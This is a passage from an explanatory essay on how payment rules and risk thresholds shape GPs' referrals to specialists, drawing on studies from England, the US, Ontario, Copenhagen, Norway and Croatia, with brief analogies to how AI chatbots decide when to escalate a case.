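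Two formulas turn these rates into separate scores for each GP. *H* is the share of patients needing referral whom the GP refers, and *F* is the share she refers of those who don't need it:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first score, *d′*, measures discrimination. Guessing gives a score of 0, and a score of 4 is close to perfect. The second, *c*, measures reluctance to refer. It is 0 for a GP who leans neither way and positive for one who needs more persuading, so *c* is high when the gatekeeper's threshold is low.

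The average GP had a *d′* of 0.77 and a *c* of 0.50. A GP with exactly these scores would refer about 45% of the patients who need it and 19% of those who don't. If she lost her reluctance to refer (*c* = 0) but was no better at telling patients apart, the figures would be 65% and 35%, so she would refer nearly twice as many people needlessly. If she kept her reluctance but raised her *d′* to 2, she would refer 69% of those who need it and only 7% of those who don't.

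GPs varied widely on both scores, from −0.28 to 1.91 for *d′* and from −1.44 to 2.02 for *c*. Kostopoulou and colleagues then compared the scores with the GPs' practice records. At practices where a larger share of urgently referred patients had cancer, GPs were more reluctant to refer (a higher *c*) but no more skilled (*d′*). A company that judges its front-line model by the share of escalated cases that really needed a human could similarly reward the model for keeping cases it should have passed on.

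Three of the patients whom GPs most often failed to refer had breathlessness, which the GPs usually attributed to a chronic lung disease. The patients they most often referred needlessly had lost weight or had a raised platelet count, and nearly all of the GPs who referred them suspected cancer. Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that a target for referral rates can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that GPs need better evidence about what symptoms mean.

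A *d′* of 0.77 may understate what GPs can do in a real consultation. The descriptions gave two symptoms at most, and the GPs couldn't ask how bad a cough was or examine anyone. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, a follow-up, also notes that a "correct" answer meant agreement with the 3% guideline, whether or not the patient would have had cancer.

Records of real patients show that GPs tended to refer the riskier patients urgently but missed many referrals. Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines in patients presenting with any of six "alarm" features*, followed people who saw a GP with a symptom such as a breast lump or rectal bleeding. Within a year, 9.9% of those referred urgently had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3.6% of those who were not. The rate in the second group was still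 above the 3% referral threshold, though some of those patients may have had tests or a routine referral instead.

### More referrals, with fewer finding cancer

Urgent referrals rose from 903,011 in 2009/10 to 2,245,524 in 2018/19, according to *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics* (Round, Ashworth and colleagues, 2021). The share of these referrals that found cancer fell from 10.8% to 7.3%, while the share of all recorded cancers that came through an urgent referral rose from 41% to 52%. A lower risk threshold should produce this pattern, but the totals show no clear effect from the 2015 guideline. Referrals grew by 14% in the year before it came out, and by 11% and 8% in the next two years.

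Between 2009/10 and 2018/19, annual referrals rose by 1.34 million and the cancers found through them rose by 66,172, or one for every 20 extra referrals. But the number of recorded cancers also grew by a third. If referrals and the cancers found through them had grown only by a third too, there would have been about 1.04 million fewer referrals in 2018/19 and 33,000 fewer cancers found this way. By this rough estimate, about 3.2% of those 1.04 million referrals led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to NICE's 3% threshold. Most of the 33,000 people would still have been diagnosed eventually, by a slower route or in an emergency department.

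Urgent referrals have kept rising. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) reports an average of 280,449 a month over the previous year, or about 3.4 million a year, including some from screening. Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025) puts the share that find cancer at around 6%. Specialists are not keeping up, and the 3% threshold does not change with the length of the queue. In June 2026 only 69.9% of patients with cancer started treatment within 62 days, against a standard of 85%.

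Practices vary widely in how often they use the pathway. *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* (Møller, Gildea and colleagues, 2015) compared each practice's urgent referrals in 2009 with the number expected from its patients' ages and sexes. The typical practice in the lowest third made 0.68 times the expected number, compared with 1.39 times in the highest third. Some of this variation is chance, because one practice sees few cancers in a year, and Møller and colleagues advise against judging individual practices by their referral rates. But rates also vary between larger areas, from 3,494 to 7,268 urgent referrals per 100,000 people in the year to March 2023, according to NHS England.

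Round and colleagues found that in 2018/19 a larger share of cancers were diagnosed through urgent referral at bigger practices and at those with younger GPs. The share was four percentage points lower in the most deprived fifth of practices than in the least deprived, after adjustment for other differences. That gap had appeared only since 2016/17.

### Whether patients live longer

Møller and colleagues followed 215,284 cancer patients from these practices for up to four years. They grouped the practices by how often they referred urgently and by how many of their cancer patients came through that route. Patients at low-use practices had a 7% higher risk of death at any given time than those at practices in the middle, while patients at high-use practices had a 4% lower risk. After four years, an estimated 52% of patients at low-use practices had died, compared with 49% in the middle group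 and 47% at high-use practices. If the low-use practices had matched the middle group, about 2,400 more of their patients might have been alive.

The share of a practice's referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis was not linked to mortality. This agrees with the signal detection study, in which that share reflected GPs' reluctance to refer rather than their skill.

A larger study of more than 1.4 million people who developed cancer between 2011 and 2015 found much the same. Patients at the fifth of practices that referred most had a 4% lower risk of death than those at the fifth that referred least, and were less likely to have late-stage cancer at diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis could account for perhaps a third to a half of the difference in mortality. Bowel cancer was an exception. More referrals were not associated with earlier stages of that disease, according to a summary by NIHR, the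 public funder of health research in England.

Nobody assigned patients to practices at random, so something else about the high-referring practices could explain the results. They might have better access to scans, or send their patients to better hospitals. Survival figures can also mislead because they are measured from diagnosis. If a man will die in December 2013 whatever his doctors do, finding his cancer six months earlier adds six months to his recorded survival without making him live any longer.

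Møller and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They compared practices and counted all their cancer patients, including those who never had an urgent referral. Comparing individual patients could have made fast referral look harmful, because GPs refer the sickest people fastest and those people die soonest. Adjusting for patients' income did not materially change the result. Measuring survival from an earlier diagnosis could explain some of the difference, but they think not all of it, because an earlier set of urgent referral guidelines had shortened the time to diagnosis by an average of only 5.4 days. They accept that unknown differences between practices could still have affected the result.

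The 5.4-day figure only partly answers the concern that earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer, since it was the average effect of a guideline and the gap between practices that refer more and less readily may be wider. Finding fewer late-stage cancers doesn't rule out this effect either, because a patient diagnosed earlier can still die on the same date. The share of cancers found through urgent referral has another weakness as a measure, because patients who ignore symptoms until an emergency lower it and are also more likely to die, even when the GP has done nothing wrong. Counting referrals alone avoids this problem, and the link with mortality is then slightly weaker but still there. Patients in the lowest third of practices on that measure had a 5% higher risk of death than those in the middle third, and those in the highest third had a 3% lower risk.

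Reluctant practices should therefore probably refer more, but the evidence can't show that 3% is the right figure. Nearly all patients in both studies were diagnosed before the 2015 guideline came out. NIHR says that researchers still need to study what the lower threshold costs a stretched health service, and that GPs may need to do more testing before they refer, especially for bowel cancer.

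## English fundholding: doctors given a budget for the operations they requested

NICE's 3% figure sets how much risk justifies a referral, but it doesn't change what a referral costs GPs. From 1991 to 1999 the NHS tried changing that cost through fundholding, a scheme in which a general practice could choose to hold a budget and pay from it for some of its patients' operations. By 1997 more than half of the population had a fundholding GP, and fundholding practices accounted for 15% of NHS spending on hospital care, according to Dusheiko and colleagues.

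### The rules of the scheme

Small practices could not join. The government first invited practices with more than 9,000 patients, according to Whitfield's *Monetarism and the General Practitioner* (1990). By 1993 the minimum was 7,000, according to *The National Health Service (Fund-holding Practices) Regulations 1993*, and it never fell below 5,000. A practice had to apply a year ahead and show that it had the computers and expertise to manage the money.

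The budget came from the local health authority. It covered drugs, some staff salaries and a list of hospital services, including most planned surgery in fields such as orthopaedics, gynaecology and eye surgery. The practice did not pay for emergencies or for some planned operations. Under the 1993 rules, it paid no more than £5,000 a year for any one patient. The health authority covered the rest, which gave GPs less reason to avoid very expensive patients.

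A practice had four years to spend a surplus on more services for its patients, equipment, health education material or better premises. The partners could not take the money as income, but improving a building they owned could raise its sale price. An MP asked how much of the savings was going into raising the value of GPs' premises, and the minister replied that the government had made no estimate (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1995). With the authority's consent, a practice could also pay its own GPs from the budget for minor procedures such as vasectomies. The regulations expressly let GPs consider how savings would benefit their other patients when deciding what to buy for one.

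The penalty for overspending was weak. The authority could reclaim money that a practice had spent outside the rules, but it often covered ordinary deficits. It could expel a practice that managed its budget badly, but it then took on the practice's debts. Overspending was common in some places. In East Surrey in 1995–96, six funds overspent by a total of £171,000, while five kept savings totalling £250,000, according to audited figures in Hansard (1997).

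One reason to be lenient was that a strict penalty would often have punished GPs for bad luck. *Risk and the GP Budget Holder* argues that the use of health care varies too much from year to year for any formula to predict it fully, and that the problem is likely to be acute for a single practice. If a practice with 7,000 patients sends an average of 420 a year for planned surgery, chance alone will move the number more than 20, or about 5%, above or below that average in roughly one year out of three.

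### The price of one more operation

In Dusheiko and colleagues' model, a fundholding practice paid the full cost of a £1,000 operation. A practice outside the scheme bore only £10 of the cost, because about 100 practices shared it through cuts to other services.

Once a fundholder had used up its budget, the authority covered any further operations, so in the model their price to the practice also fell to £10. The weak penalty therefore removed most of the incentive from the practices that were spending the most.

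When fundholding ended in April 1999, all practices joined new local groups that bought hospital care together. A typical group had 21 practices, so each practice's share of a £1,000 operation was about £48. That was nearly five times the old share but a small fraction of what a fundholder had paid.

Dusheiko and colleagues tested whether this dilution affected GPs' decisions. If it did, practices in smaller groups should have sent fewer patients to hospital, because each bore a larger share of the cost. Their estimates for 2000/01 suggested this but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. GPs may not have noticed the difference between two such small prices.

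The same dilution can happen inside an AI company that pays for its own stronger model. If a hundred teams share the computing bill, the team that sets the front-line model's threshold may bear only part of the cost of each escalation.

### What happened when the budgets ended

Practices chose whether to join, and GPs who already referred fewer patients may have found a budget more attractive, so simply comparing fundholders with other practices is misleading. The abolition of fundholding gives a fairer test, as the blog Healthcare Economist (2006) explains, because the government took the budgets away from every fundholder, whatever its GPs wanted.

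Dusheiko and colleagues followed 7,105 practices for two years before and two years after the abolition of fundholding. They used differences in differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

| Planned surgical admissions per 1,000 patients | 1997/98 | 2000/01 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former fundholders | 55.1 | 61.4 | +6.3 |
| Other practices | 56.8 | 61.6 | +4.7 |

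After fundholding was abolished, admissions rose by 6.3 per 1,000 at former fundholders. They also rose by 4.7 at practices that had never held a budget, perhaps because the government was paying for more surgery to shorten waiting lists. Abolition could therefore explain only about 1.5 of the rise at former fundholders.

After adjusting for differences in waiting times, patients' ages and incomes, and other features of the practices, the researchers found that fundholders had 3.44 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients than other practices in 1997/98 and 1.48 fewer in 2000/01. The budgets no longer existed in 2000/01, so the remaining gap of 1.48, or 43% of the original, reflects the kind of practice that had chosen to join. The other 1.96, or 57%, is the estimated effect of the incentive. A study that compared the two groups only while the scheme was running would have overstated this effect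 by about 75%.

The main estimate compares the second-to-last year of fundholding with the second year after it, because the years immediately before and after abolition were less informative. Patients waited 110 days on average, so many who had surgery in one year had been referred the year before. Fundholders could also postpone referrals until after the budgets ended, or try one last time to build up savings, which they were allowed to keep. Their admissions dipped slightly relative to other practices in the final year.

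The 2003 working paper counted all planned admissions in the main surgical fields, including some that fundholders didn't pay for. The published study, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and Jacobs, 2005), separated out the chargeable operations. Abolishing fundholding raised these by 3.5% to 5.1% among former fundholders, compared with 3.3% for all planned admissions in the working paper.

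Admissions from former fundholders might have risen for another reason, such as nearby hospitals opening more beds. But extra beds should also have raised the admissions that fundholders never paid for. Dusheiko and colleagues therefore compared the change in admissions for chargeable operations at former fundholders with the change at other practices, then subtracted the same difference for uncovered admissions. They estimated that abolishing fundholding raised admissions for chargeable operations by 4.9% when they used uncovered planned operations for the subtraction, and by 3.5% when they used emergencies.

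A GP could also have saved money by getting a patient on the waiting list into hospital as an emergency, because the authority paid for emergencies. The working paper found no sign of this, since fundholders' emergency admissions were about the same as other practices' both before and after fundholding was abolished.

Some of the effect could come from recording errors. Fundholders had a reason to dispute hospital charges for patients who belonged to other practices, but no reason to report missing charges. Their recorded admissions would therefore have been too low until April 1999, when the abolition of fundholding immediately removed their reason to check. But the gap between the two groups kept narrowing into the second year after abolition, so Dusheiko and colleagues conclude that at least part of the change was real.

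Practices that joined fundholding early responded more strongly to its abolition, which raised their chargeable admissions by about 8%. In the working paper, which covers all planned surgery, the effect was 6.2% for practices that joined in the first four years and 1.2% for those that joined in the last three. The early practices may have been more businesslike, and some researchers think they received more generous budgets. The final group joined only in April 1997, so some of its patients who had surgery in 1997/98 had been referred before their practice had a budget.

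### Inflating the budget in advance

In the early years of the scheme, health authorities based a new fundholder's budget on how much hospital care its patients had used in the year before it joined. The authority paid for that care, so a practice could get a bigger budget by referring more patients while it waited to enter.

*Do doctors respond to financial incentives?* (Croxson, Propper and Perkins, 2001) examined four years of admissions from nearly 60 practices in North West Anglia. Planned admissions rose by about 10% in the year used to set a practice's budget and fell by a similar amount the following year.

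Suppose a practice normally requests 400 operations a year at £1,000 each. If it requests 440 in the year before joining, its budget is £440,000 instead of £400,000. It can then go back to 400 and have £40,000 left over every year without treating fewer patients than before. Croxson and colleagues found that budgets stayed inflated for as long as the scheme lasted.

The rise and the fall were about the same size, so the GPs had probably brought forward operations for patients who would otherwise have waited, according to a newspaper summary of the research (Propper, 1999, *Podium*). Those patients gained from earlier treatment. But the larger budgets came out of a fixed total, which left less money for patients at other practices.

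If GPs did bring operations forward, some of the next year's fall happened because those patients had already had their surgery, and the 10% figure exaggerates the budget's long-run effect on GPs' threshold for referral. The abolition study avoids most of this problem because it measures what happened when fundholding ended.

Budgets based on patients' characteristics would have been harder to inflate. The government's plan, *Practice Budgets for General Medical Practitioners* (1989), said that elderly patients would bring in more money than younger ones, and referring more patients doesn't change their ages. But this kind of formula can leave a practice short of money if its patients are unusually ill for their age. Designers of AI services face a similar choice. If a company pays a chatbot vendor for escalating less than in the previous quarter, the vendor has a reason to escalate heavily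 first.

### Bonuses and withheld pay in the United States

American insurers offered rewards that doctors could keep for themselves. Gaynor, Rebitzer and Taylor (2001), in *Incentives in HMOs*, studied a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care through a network of doctors. Each member had to choose a primary care doctor as gatekeeper. The HMO grouped these doctors into panels of 3 to 30 and held back 20% of their fees. If a panel's average spending on its patients, including hospital care, stayed below a target, its doctors got the withheld fees back and shared half of the saving.

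A typical doctor's expected income rose by about 10 cents for each $1 cut from medical spending, and this incentive reduced spending by an estimated 5%. The English and American percentages measure different things, but they suggest that letting doctors keep 10% of the saving as personal income can influence them about as much as putting the whole saving into a fund for equipment and premises.

The HMO's panels also provide a better test of dilution than the English data. A doctor in a large panel has less influence on whether the panel meets its target, so the reward should have less effect on what she does. As expected, increasing a panel from 10 doctors to 12 was associated with $6.58 more spending per member per month, or about 7%. The same researchers' figures for individual doctors imply a difference of only about 70 cents, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

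In 1997 new federal rules barred insurers from putting more than 25% of a doctor's pay at risk. The HMO halved the amount it withheld and tied part of the bonus to quality measures, such as how many children a doctor's practice had immunised. The link between panel size and spending then became much weaker, as would be expected if the financial incentive had been causing it.

One doctor told Gaynor and colleagues that their panel had sharply reduced referrals to dermatologists by learning which skin conditions it could safely treat itself. A financial incentive can therefore make a gatekeeper better at judging which cases need referral, as well as change its threshold. However, when Grumbach, Osmond and colleagues (1998) surveyed 766 primary care doctors in California for *Primary care physicians' experience of financial incentives in managed-care systems*, 57% felt pressure from insurers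 to limit referrals, and 17% believed that this pressure compromised patients' care. The odds of reporting harmful pressure were 2.5 times as high among doctors whose pay depended partly on referrals (plausible range 1.2 to 5). The survey did not check the doctors' impressions against what happened to patients.

England returned to shared budgets on a larger scale in 2013, when GP-led groups, each representing all the practices in its area, took control of about two-thirds of the NHS budget. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* (Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues, 2017) found no change in the trend in hospital admissions. But by the end of 2015, GPs' referrals were leading to 19% more first visits to specialists than expected from the earlier trend. There was no such rise in Scotland, which did not have the reform. Dilution of the incentive across practices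 could explain why referrals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggested that GPs might refer more because the extra administrative work left them less time. They could not rule out other events at the time as a cause of the rise.

### Whether patients needed the missing operations

An effect of 1.96 admissions per 1,000 patients means about 14 fewer operations a year at a practice with 7,000 patients. Neither English study shows whether those 14 people needed surgery, because both counted admissions, which fall by the same amount whether a GP avoids a needless referral or fails to make a necessary one.

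Dusheiko and colleagues assume in their model that GPs rank patients by how much they would benefit and refer everyone above a certain point. If they do, a budget affects only the patients who would have gained least. But if GPs rank patients badly, some of the 14 would have gained a great deal. To find out, researchers would have had to follow the patients whom GPs decided not to refer.

Propper points out that fewer NHS admissions don't necessarily mean worse care, because GPs may have treated some patients themselves or sent them to private hospitals. *Taking Care of the Budget?* (Pinchbeck, 2016) summarizes earlier research, which found that fundholders' patients had shorter waits for surgery but were less satisfied with their care overall.

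Pinchbeck's own study comes closer to measuring need. It compared practices whose GPs helped to run the new budget groups with similar practices whose GPs did not, in the years before the groups formally took over in 2013. Where GPs helped to run the groups, the share of patients whom specialists discharged after a single appointment fell by about 1%, which suggests slightly fewer needless referrals. But hospital admissions for conditions that a GP could have treated rose by 1.3% to 3%, although these estimates are imprecise. Pinchbeck suggests that the GPs may have cut quality to save money, or that running the groups may have distracted them from their patients.

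## Ontario, Norway and Copenhagen: flat pay against fees for the doctor's own work

English fundholding changed what a referral cost the GP. Other health systems have kept specialist care free to the GP and changed how they pay for the GP's own work. In Allard and colleagues' model, a GP who bears no cost for specialist care and is paid by capitation, a fixed amount per registered patient, refers everyone. Real doctors respond far less strongly, but mostly in the predicted direction.

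### Ontario's switch from fees to capitation

In Ontario, Canada, patients need a referral to see a specialist, and public insurance pays for the visit. Family doctors can choose between two main payment schemes (Somé, Devlin and colleagues, 2020, *Stirring the pot*). Under "blended fee-for-service", doctors earn most of their income from fees. Under "blended capitation", they earn most of it from a fixed sum per patient, adjusted for age and sex. Doctors on this scheme still get 15% of the usual fee for each service that the fixed sum covers, and the full fee for anything else (Liddy, Singh and colleagues, 2014, *What is the impact of primary care model type on specialist referral*).

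Suppose a doctor can treat a rash in one more visit. The usual fee is $40, and she values the time the visit takes at $20. If she refers the patient, she gets no fee but doesn't spend the time. Under blended fee-for-service, she gains $20 by treating the rash herself. Under blended capitation, her fee is only $6, so she loses $14. She therefore has a small reason to keep the patient under blended fee-for-service, but a small reason to refer under blended capitation.

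*Family physician remuneration schemes and specialist referrals* (Sarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) used records from 2005 to 2013 to study doctors who switched from blended fee-for-service to blended capitation. Switching raised their referrals by about 5% to 7% a year, and the cost of those referrals was 7% to 9% higher. This is a modest response to an 85% cut in the fee for many everyday services.

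Doctors chose whether to switch to capitation, and those who wanted to do less of the work themselves had a good reason to do so. Sarma and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. Inverse probability weighting makes the doctors who switched and those who stayed on fees more alike in their recorded characteristics. A doctor who stayed despite an 80% chance of switching, given her characteristics, counts as five doctors (1 ÷ 0.2), while one who stayed with a 20% chance of switching counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). Fixed effects compares each doctor with herself over time, which removes permanent differences between doctors, such as a lifelong habit of caution.

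Neither method can separate the effect of the switch from the effect of another change that happens at the same time. For example, a doctor who decides to slow down before retirement might choose capitation and also start referring more. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the payment scheme explains part of the increase.

An earlier paper, Kantarevic and Kralj's *Quality and Quantity in Primary Care Mixed Payment Models*, found the opposite in the first two years of the capitation scheme, when its doctors had lower referral rates than those on blended fees. The capitation doctors also provided about 6% fewer services and visits a day, which gave them fewer occasions to refer. In an announcement by Western University, Sarma said the early reduction in referrals did not last. The first doctors to join may have differed from later ones, or habits may have taken time to change.

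Comparisons of doctors at a single point in time depend heavily on how researchers adjust for differences between patients. Liddy and colleagues found that in 2008–10, doctors on blended fees made 827 referrals per 1,000 patients a year and capitated doctors without a wider care team made 814, a difference that could be due to chance. But the fee-paid doctors' patients were sicker and more likely to live in cities. After adjustment for these and other differences, the fee-paid doctors made 676 referrals and the capitated doctors 719. The adjustment may go too far, because it measures sickness by recorded diagnoses, and doctors who see their patients more often may record more of them. The count included X-rays and scans, which made up 40% of all referrals.

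The gap was wider in 2019. *Association between primary care physicians' practice models and referral rates to specialists* (Rahman, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2025) covered 9,301 Ontario doctors. Capitated doctors without a team made 34.7 referrals per 100 patients, compared with 28.3 for doctors on blended fees and 20.2 for solo doctors paid only by fees. After adjustment, the capitated doctors still made roughly 14% to 18% more referrals than those on blended fees, at least twice the effect that Sarma and colleagues found among doctors who switched. The effect of capitation may have grown, or doctors who like to refer may have moved to capitation. The figure for solo doctors may be too low, because the study counted only referrals by a patient's regular doctor and the solo doctors' patients had not formally enrolled with one.

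Ontario also paid for nurses, pharmacists, social workers and other staff to join some capitated practices, partly to reduce the need for specialists. In 2008–10, doctors with such teams referred 3.5% less than capitated doctors without them. By 2019 there was little or no difference after adjustment. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a larger team can also create demand for specialists, for example when a physiotherapist recommends seeing an orthopaedic surgeon.

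### Copenhagen's move towards fees

Copenhagen changed its GPs' pay in the opposite direction, and the GPs could not choose which scheme to join. In October 1987 the city's GPs moved from capitation to the mix of capitation and fees that GPs elsewhere in Denmark already had. Jensen (2009) reports in *Starve the Doctor* that they had been earning about 8% less than GPs in the surrounding county, and that their workload per patient had grown. Fees made up two-thirds of the new mix according to Jensen, but half according to Flierman and Groenewegen in *Introducing fees for services with professional uncertainty*.

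For *Changing remuneration systems*, Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues (1990) asked GPs in the city to record their work for one week in each of March 1987, March 1988 and November 1988. Seventy-one GPs provided usable records for all three weeks. GPs in the surrounding county, whose payment system did not change, served as a control group. The table shows the city GPs' rates per registered patient, with March 1987 set at 100.

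| | March 1988 | November 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to specialists | 90.1 | 77.0 |
| Referrals to hospital | 87.4 | 68.4 |
| Tests and examinations with a new fee | 138.1 | 159.5 |
| Treatments with a new fee | 194.6 | 194.8 |

By November 1988, referrals to specialists had fallen by 23% and referrals to hospital by 32%. Treatments that now earned a fee had nearly doubled, while in the county they had risen by only 15%.

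These falls in referrals are much larger than the change in Ontario, but less certain. Both March figures could be due to chance. The November figures are unlikely to be, but they compare autumn with spring, when patients may have different illnesses. Only about half of the city's GPs had agreed to take part, and one week is a small sample of a doctor's work. But the new payment system applied to every GP in the city, so doctors could not choose the scheme that suited them, as they could in Ontario.

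The new fees covered jobs such as removing warts, opening abscesses and treating large wounds, which a GP can do herself or leave to someone else. Flierman and Groenewegen expected fees to most affect the services whose proper use was least clear to doctors. The pattern of increases fitted this, so a fee may matter most in borderline cases.

The GPs' total contacts with patients rose by 12% at first, compared with 6% in the county, but by November the two groups' increases were almost the same. Krasnik and colleagues suggest that GPs aimed for a certain income and did not try to earn more once they had reached it.

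### How Norwegian doctors describe fees

In a Norwegian trial in the 1990s, capitation replaced a fixed practice allowance, and fees became a smaller part of GPs' income. Iversen and Lurås (2000), in *The effect of capitation on GPs' referral decisions*, predicted that GPs would refer more, both because fees were smaller and because payment per patient rewards a longer list, which leaves less time for each person. Their exploratory study of GPs in the trial supported the prediction. Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen (2014), in *Physician payment methods*, say the additional referrals went to private clinics for services that the GPs could have provided.

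GPs' own accounts suggest that fees can also encourage referrals. For *Time is money* (2024), Kraft, Hoff and colleagues interviewed 33 Norwegian GPs in six groups in 2022. Most were self-employed, which in Norway typically means earning about 70% of their income from fees and 30% from capitation. They knew which work paid well. One said freezing warts paid far too much for something so simple. Another felt guilty whenever he ordered a 24-hour blood pressure recording, which is simple and well paid. He usually thought the patient needed it, but he had noticed that he ordered more than many of his colleagues.

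The GPs said money did not decide whether they referred a patient, and that they earned little or nothing directly from referrals. But patients often asked for referrals that the GPs considered pointless, and refusing took much longer than agreeing. "If you're in a hurry or having a bad day, we give in," one said. A GP on a fixed salary also found refusing slower, so fees do not create the problem, but they make refusing more expensive because a GP who spends ten minutes arguing with one patient could have earned another fee by seeing the next.

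Fees therefore give GPs a reason to keep patients they can treat profitably and to refer patients who insist on a referral. The first effect is probably stronger overall, since earlier studies cited by Kraft and colleagues link fee-for-service to fewer referrals than capitation or salary. The GPs may also have understated how much money affected them. They were talking in front of colleagues, and when they described doctors who exploited the fee system, they usually meant others.

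### Who pays the specialist

In Croatia, both GPs and hospitals had a reason to want more referrals. Vončina, Strizrep and colleagues (2012), in *Croatian 2008-2010 health insurance reform*, explain that from 1993 GPs received a flat sum per patient, while hospitals charged for each specialist examination, so a referral saved the GP work and brought the hospital income. By 2008 GPs were making 7.5 million referrals a year, 49% more than in 1995, even though the national insurer had tried to limit the number. GPs' home visits had fallen by 47% since 1990.

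Croatia had no comparison group, and patients were also visiting their GPs more often, so payment cannot account for the whole increase. After the reform, GPs earned 80% of their income from capitation and 20% from their activities. Hospitals did not always gain from another patient, because each had an annual budget and the insurer was supposed to stop paying once the hospital reached it. Large city hospitals tended to exceed their budgets, while small county hospitals struggled to provide enough services to use theirs up, so the small ones had more to gain from referrals.

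A company would create a similar problem if it paid its chatbot vendor a flat fee and its outsourced call centre per call, because neither would have a financial reason to question an escalation.

Capitation can raise or lower referrals, depending on whether the flat sum also has to cover the specialist's bill. The Ontario doctor loses $14 by treating the patient with the rash and nothing by referring her. If the doctor also had to pay for the specialist's first appointment, which Liddy and colleagues price at $150, referring the patient would leave the doctor $136 worse off than treating her. The doctor would then have a strong reason to keep the patient, as English fundholders did.

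A flat sum can also cover only some of a clinic's services. *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes, healthcare utilization, and referrals* examined malaria outpatients in Ghana, where providers could refer patients to higher-level services that the flat sum didn't cover, sometimes in the same building, and charge extra for them. Capitation raised the probability of such a referral by about 14 percentage points.

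Ontario is a weaker example of doctors avoiding referrals that cost them money. Capitated doctors there can lose part of a bonus when their patients get care from other GPs. Rahman and colleagues think this may be why doctors in team practices referred relatively few patients to GPs who specialise in areas such as sports or pain medicine. But the teams often had their own physiotherapists and other staff to treat these patients, which could explain the low number of referrals equally well.

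### Whether the additional referrals helped patients

None of the Ontario studies established whether the additional referrals were useful. In the Western University announcement, Sarma said the next step was to find out why referrals had risen and whether patients needed them. The increase would be good for patients if capitated doctors were sending more people with possible cancer to an oncologist, but it would waste specialists' time if they were referring patients with rashes they could have treated themselves. Liddy and colleagues estimated that the lower referral rate of fee-paid doctors saved $22.3 million in first appointments, but they did not know whether a lower rate was more appropriate.

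Jensen studied patients' health in Copenhagen using records of first-born babies from 1982 to 1992. Babies whose mothers had a capitated GP during pregnancy weighed 1.5% less at birth than would be expected under the mixed system, and they were 39% more likely to be premature. The effect appeared only among mothers under 27. This suggests that at least some of the extra care GPs provided when they could charge for it was useful.

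The estimate depends on the city and the surrounding county otherwise changing in similar ways. In 1990 women in the city averaged 2.2 ultrasound scans per pregnancy, against 1.7 in the county. If scanning grew faster in the city, that could explain some of the improvement in babies' health. Jensen found similar trends in hospital births in the two areas, which is only indirect evidence that scanning grew at the same rate. Even if fees improved care during pregnancy, the patients whom Copenhagen's GPs stopped referring had many other conditions, and some of them may have needed a specialist.

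## England's £20 payment for asking a specialist's advice

From April 2025 to March 2026, the NHS in England paid GPs for asking a specialist's advice about a patient, which it calls "advice and guidance". This is a step between treating the patient and referring her, whereas the fees in Ontario and Copenhagen were for treating patients directly.

### Asking as a third option

A GP who isn't sure whether a patient needs a specialist can write to one, usually through the NHS's electronic referral system, and attach the patient's history, test results or a photograph. The specialist reads the request without seeing the patient and can suggest a treatment, ask for more tests or, if the GP agreed in advance, turn the request into a referral.

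NHS England's *Specialist Advice Management Information* (2023) defines this as "pre-referral" advice, and it doesn't start the clock on the patient's right to treatment within 18 weeks. "Post-referral" advice comes after a GP has asked for an appointment. A specialist reviews the referral letter and may send back advice instead of seeing the patient.

An invented example shows when asking for advice is worthwhile. A specialist appointment costs £150, failing to refer a patient who needs one costs £2,000, and asking for advice costs £30 in the two doctors' time. Working only from the GP's letter, the specialist calls in 90% of the patients who need an appointment and 20% of those who don't. Each request therefore costs £30, plus £150 if the specialist calls the patient in, or £2,000 if a patient who needs an appointment is left with the GP.

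| Chance that the patient needs a specialist | Average cost of keeping | Average cost of asking | Average cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £40 | £66 | £150 |
| 5% | £100 | £75 | £150 |
| 15% | £300 | £106 | £150 |
| 40% | £800 | £182 | £150 |

Asking is cheapest when the chance is between about 3.5% and 30%. If GPs couldn't ask, they should refer everyone above 7.5% and keep the rest. Advice prevents some referrals among patients between 7.5% and 30%, but it creates some among those between 3.5% and 7.5%, because the specialist calls in patients whom the GP would have kept. Both changes are improvements in this example, but only the first shortens a waiting list.

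The result depends on how much a specialist can tell without examining the patient. Dermatologists can often judge a rash from a photograph, but a surgeon may need to move a painful knee to assess it. A front-line AI model could similarly ask a stronger model one question and then finish the conversation itself.

### The terms of the payment

Under NHS England's *Enhanced Service Specification*, a practice could claim £20 per patient for each episode of care, however many messages the GP and specialist exchanged. The payment covered only advice sought before a referral, and its stated purpose was to recognise the work that asking creates for a practice. The £80 million budget was enough for 4 million claims, and local NHS boards could cap how many each practice made. NHS England expected up to 4 million requests in 2025/26, compared with 2.4 million in 2023/24, and hoped that 2 million of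 them would divert a patient from hospital care.

A GP earned the £20 for asking, whatever the specialist replied. Hospitals had an incentive to reply with advice, because under a 2022 plan they could count diverted requests towards the outpatient target that qualified them for extra money, according to *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care* (Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie, 2026), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. Neither the GP's payment nor the hospital's depended on how the patient fared.

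A fee for asking makes a GP more likely to ask about patients she would otherwise have referred, but also about patients she would otherwise have treated alone. If the GP in the example weighs all the costs in the table and also earns £20 per request, she will ask about anyone with a chance between 2.4% and 36%, instead of between 3.5% and 30%. The NHS wanted the extra requests about patients between 30% and 36%, but it paid the same £20 for those about patients between 2.4% and 3.5%.

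### A rise that began before the fee

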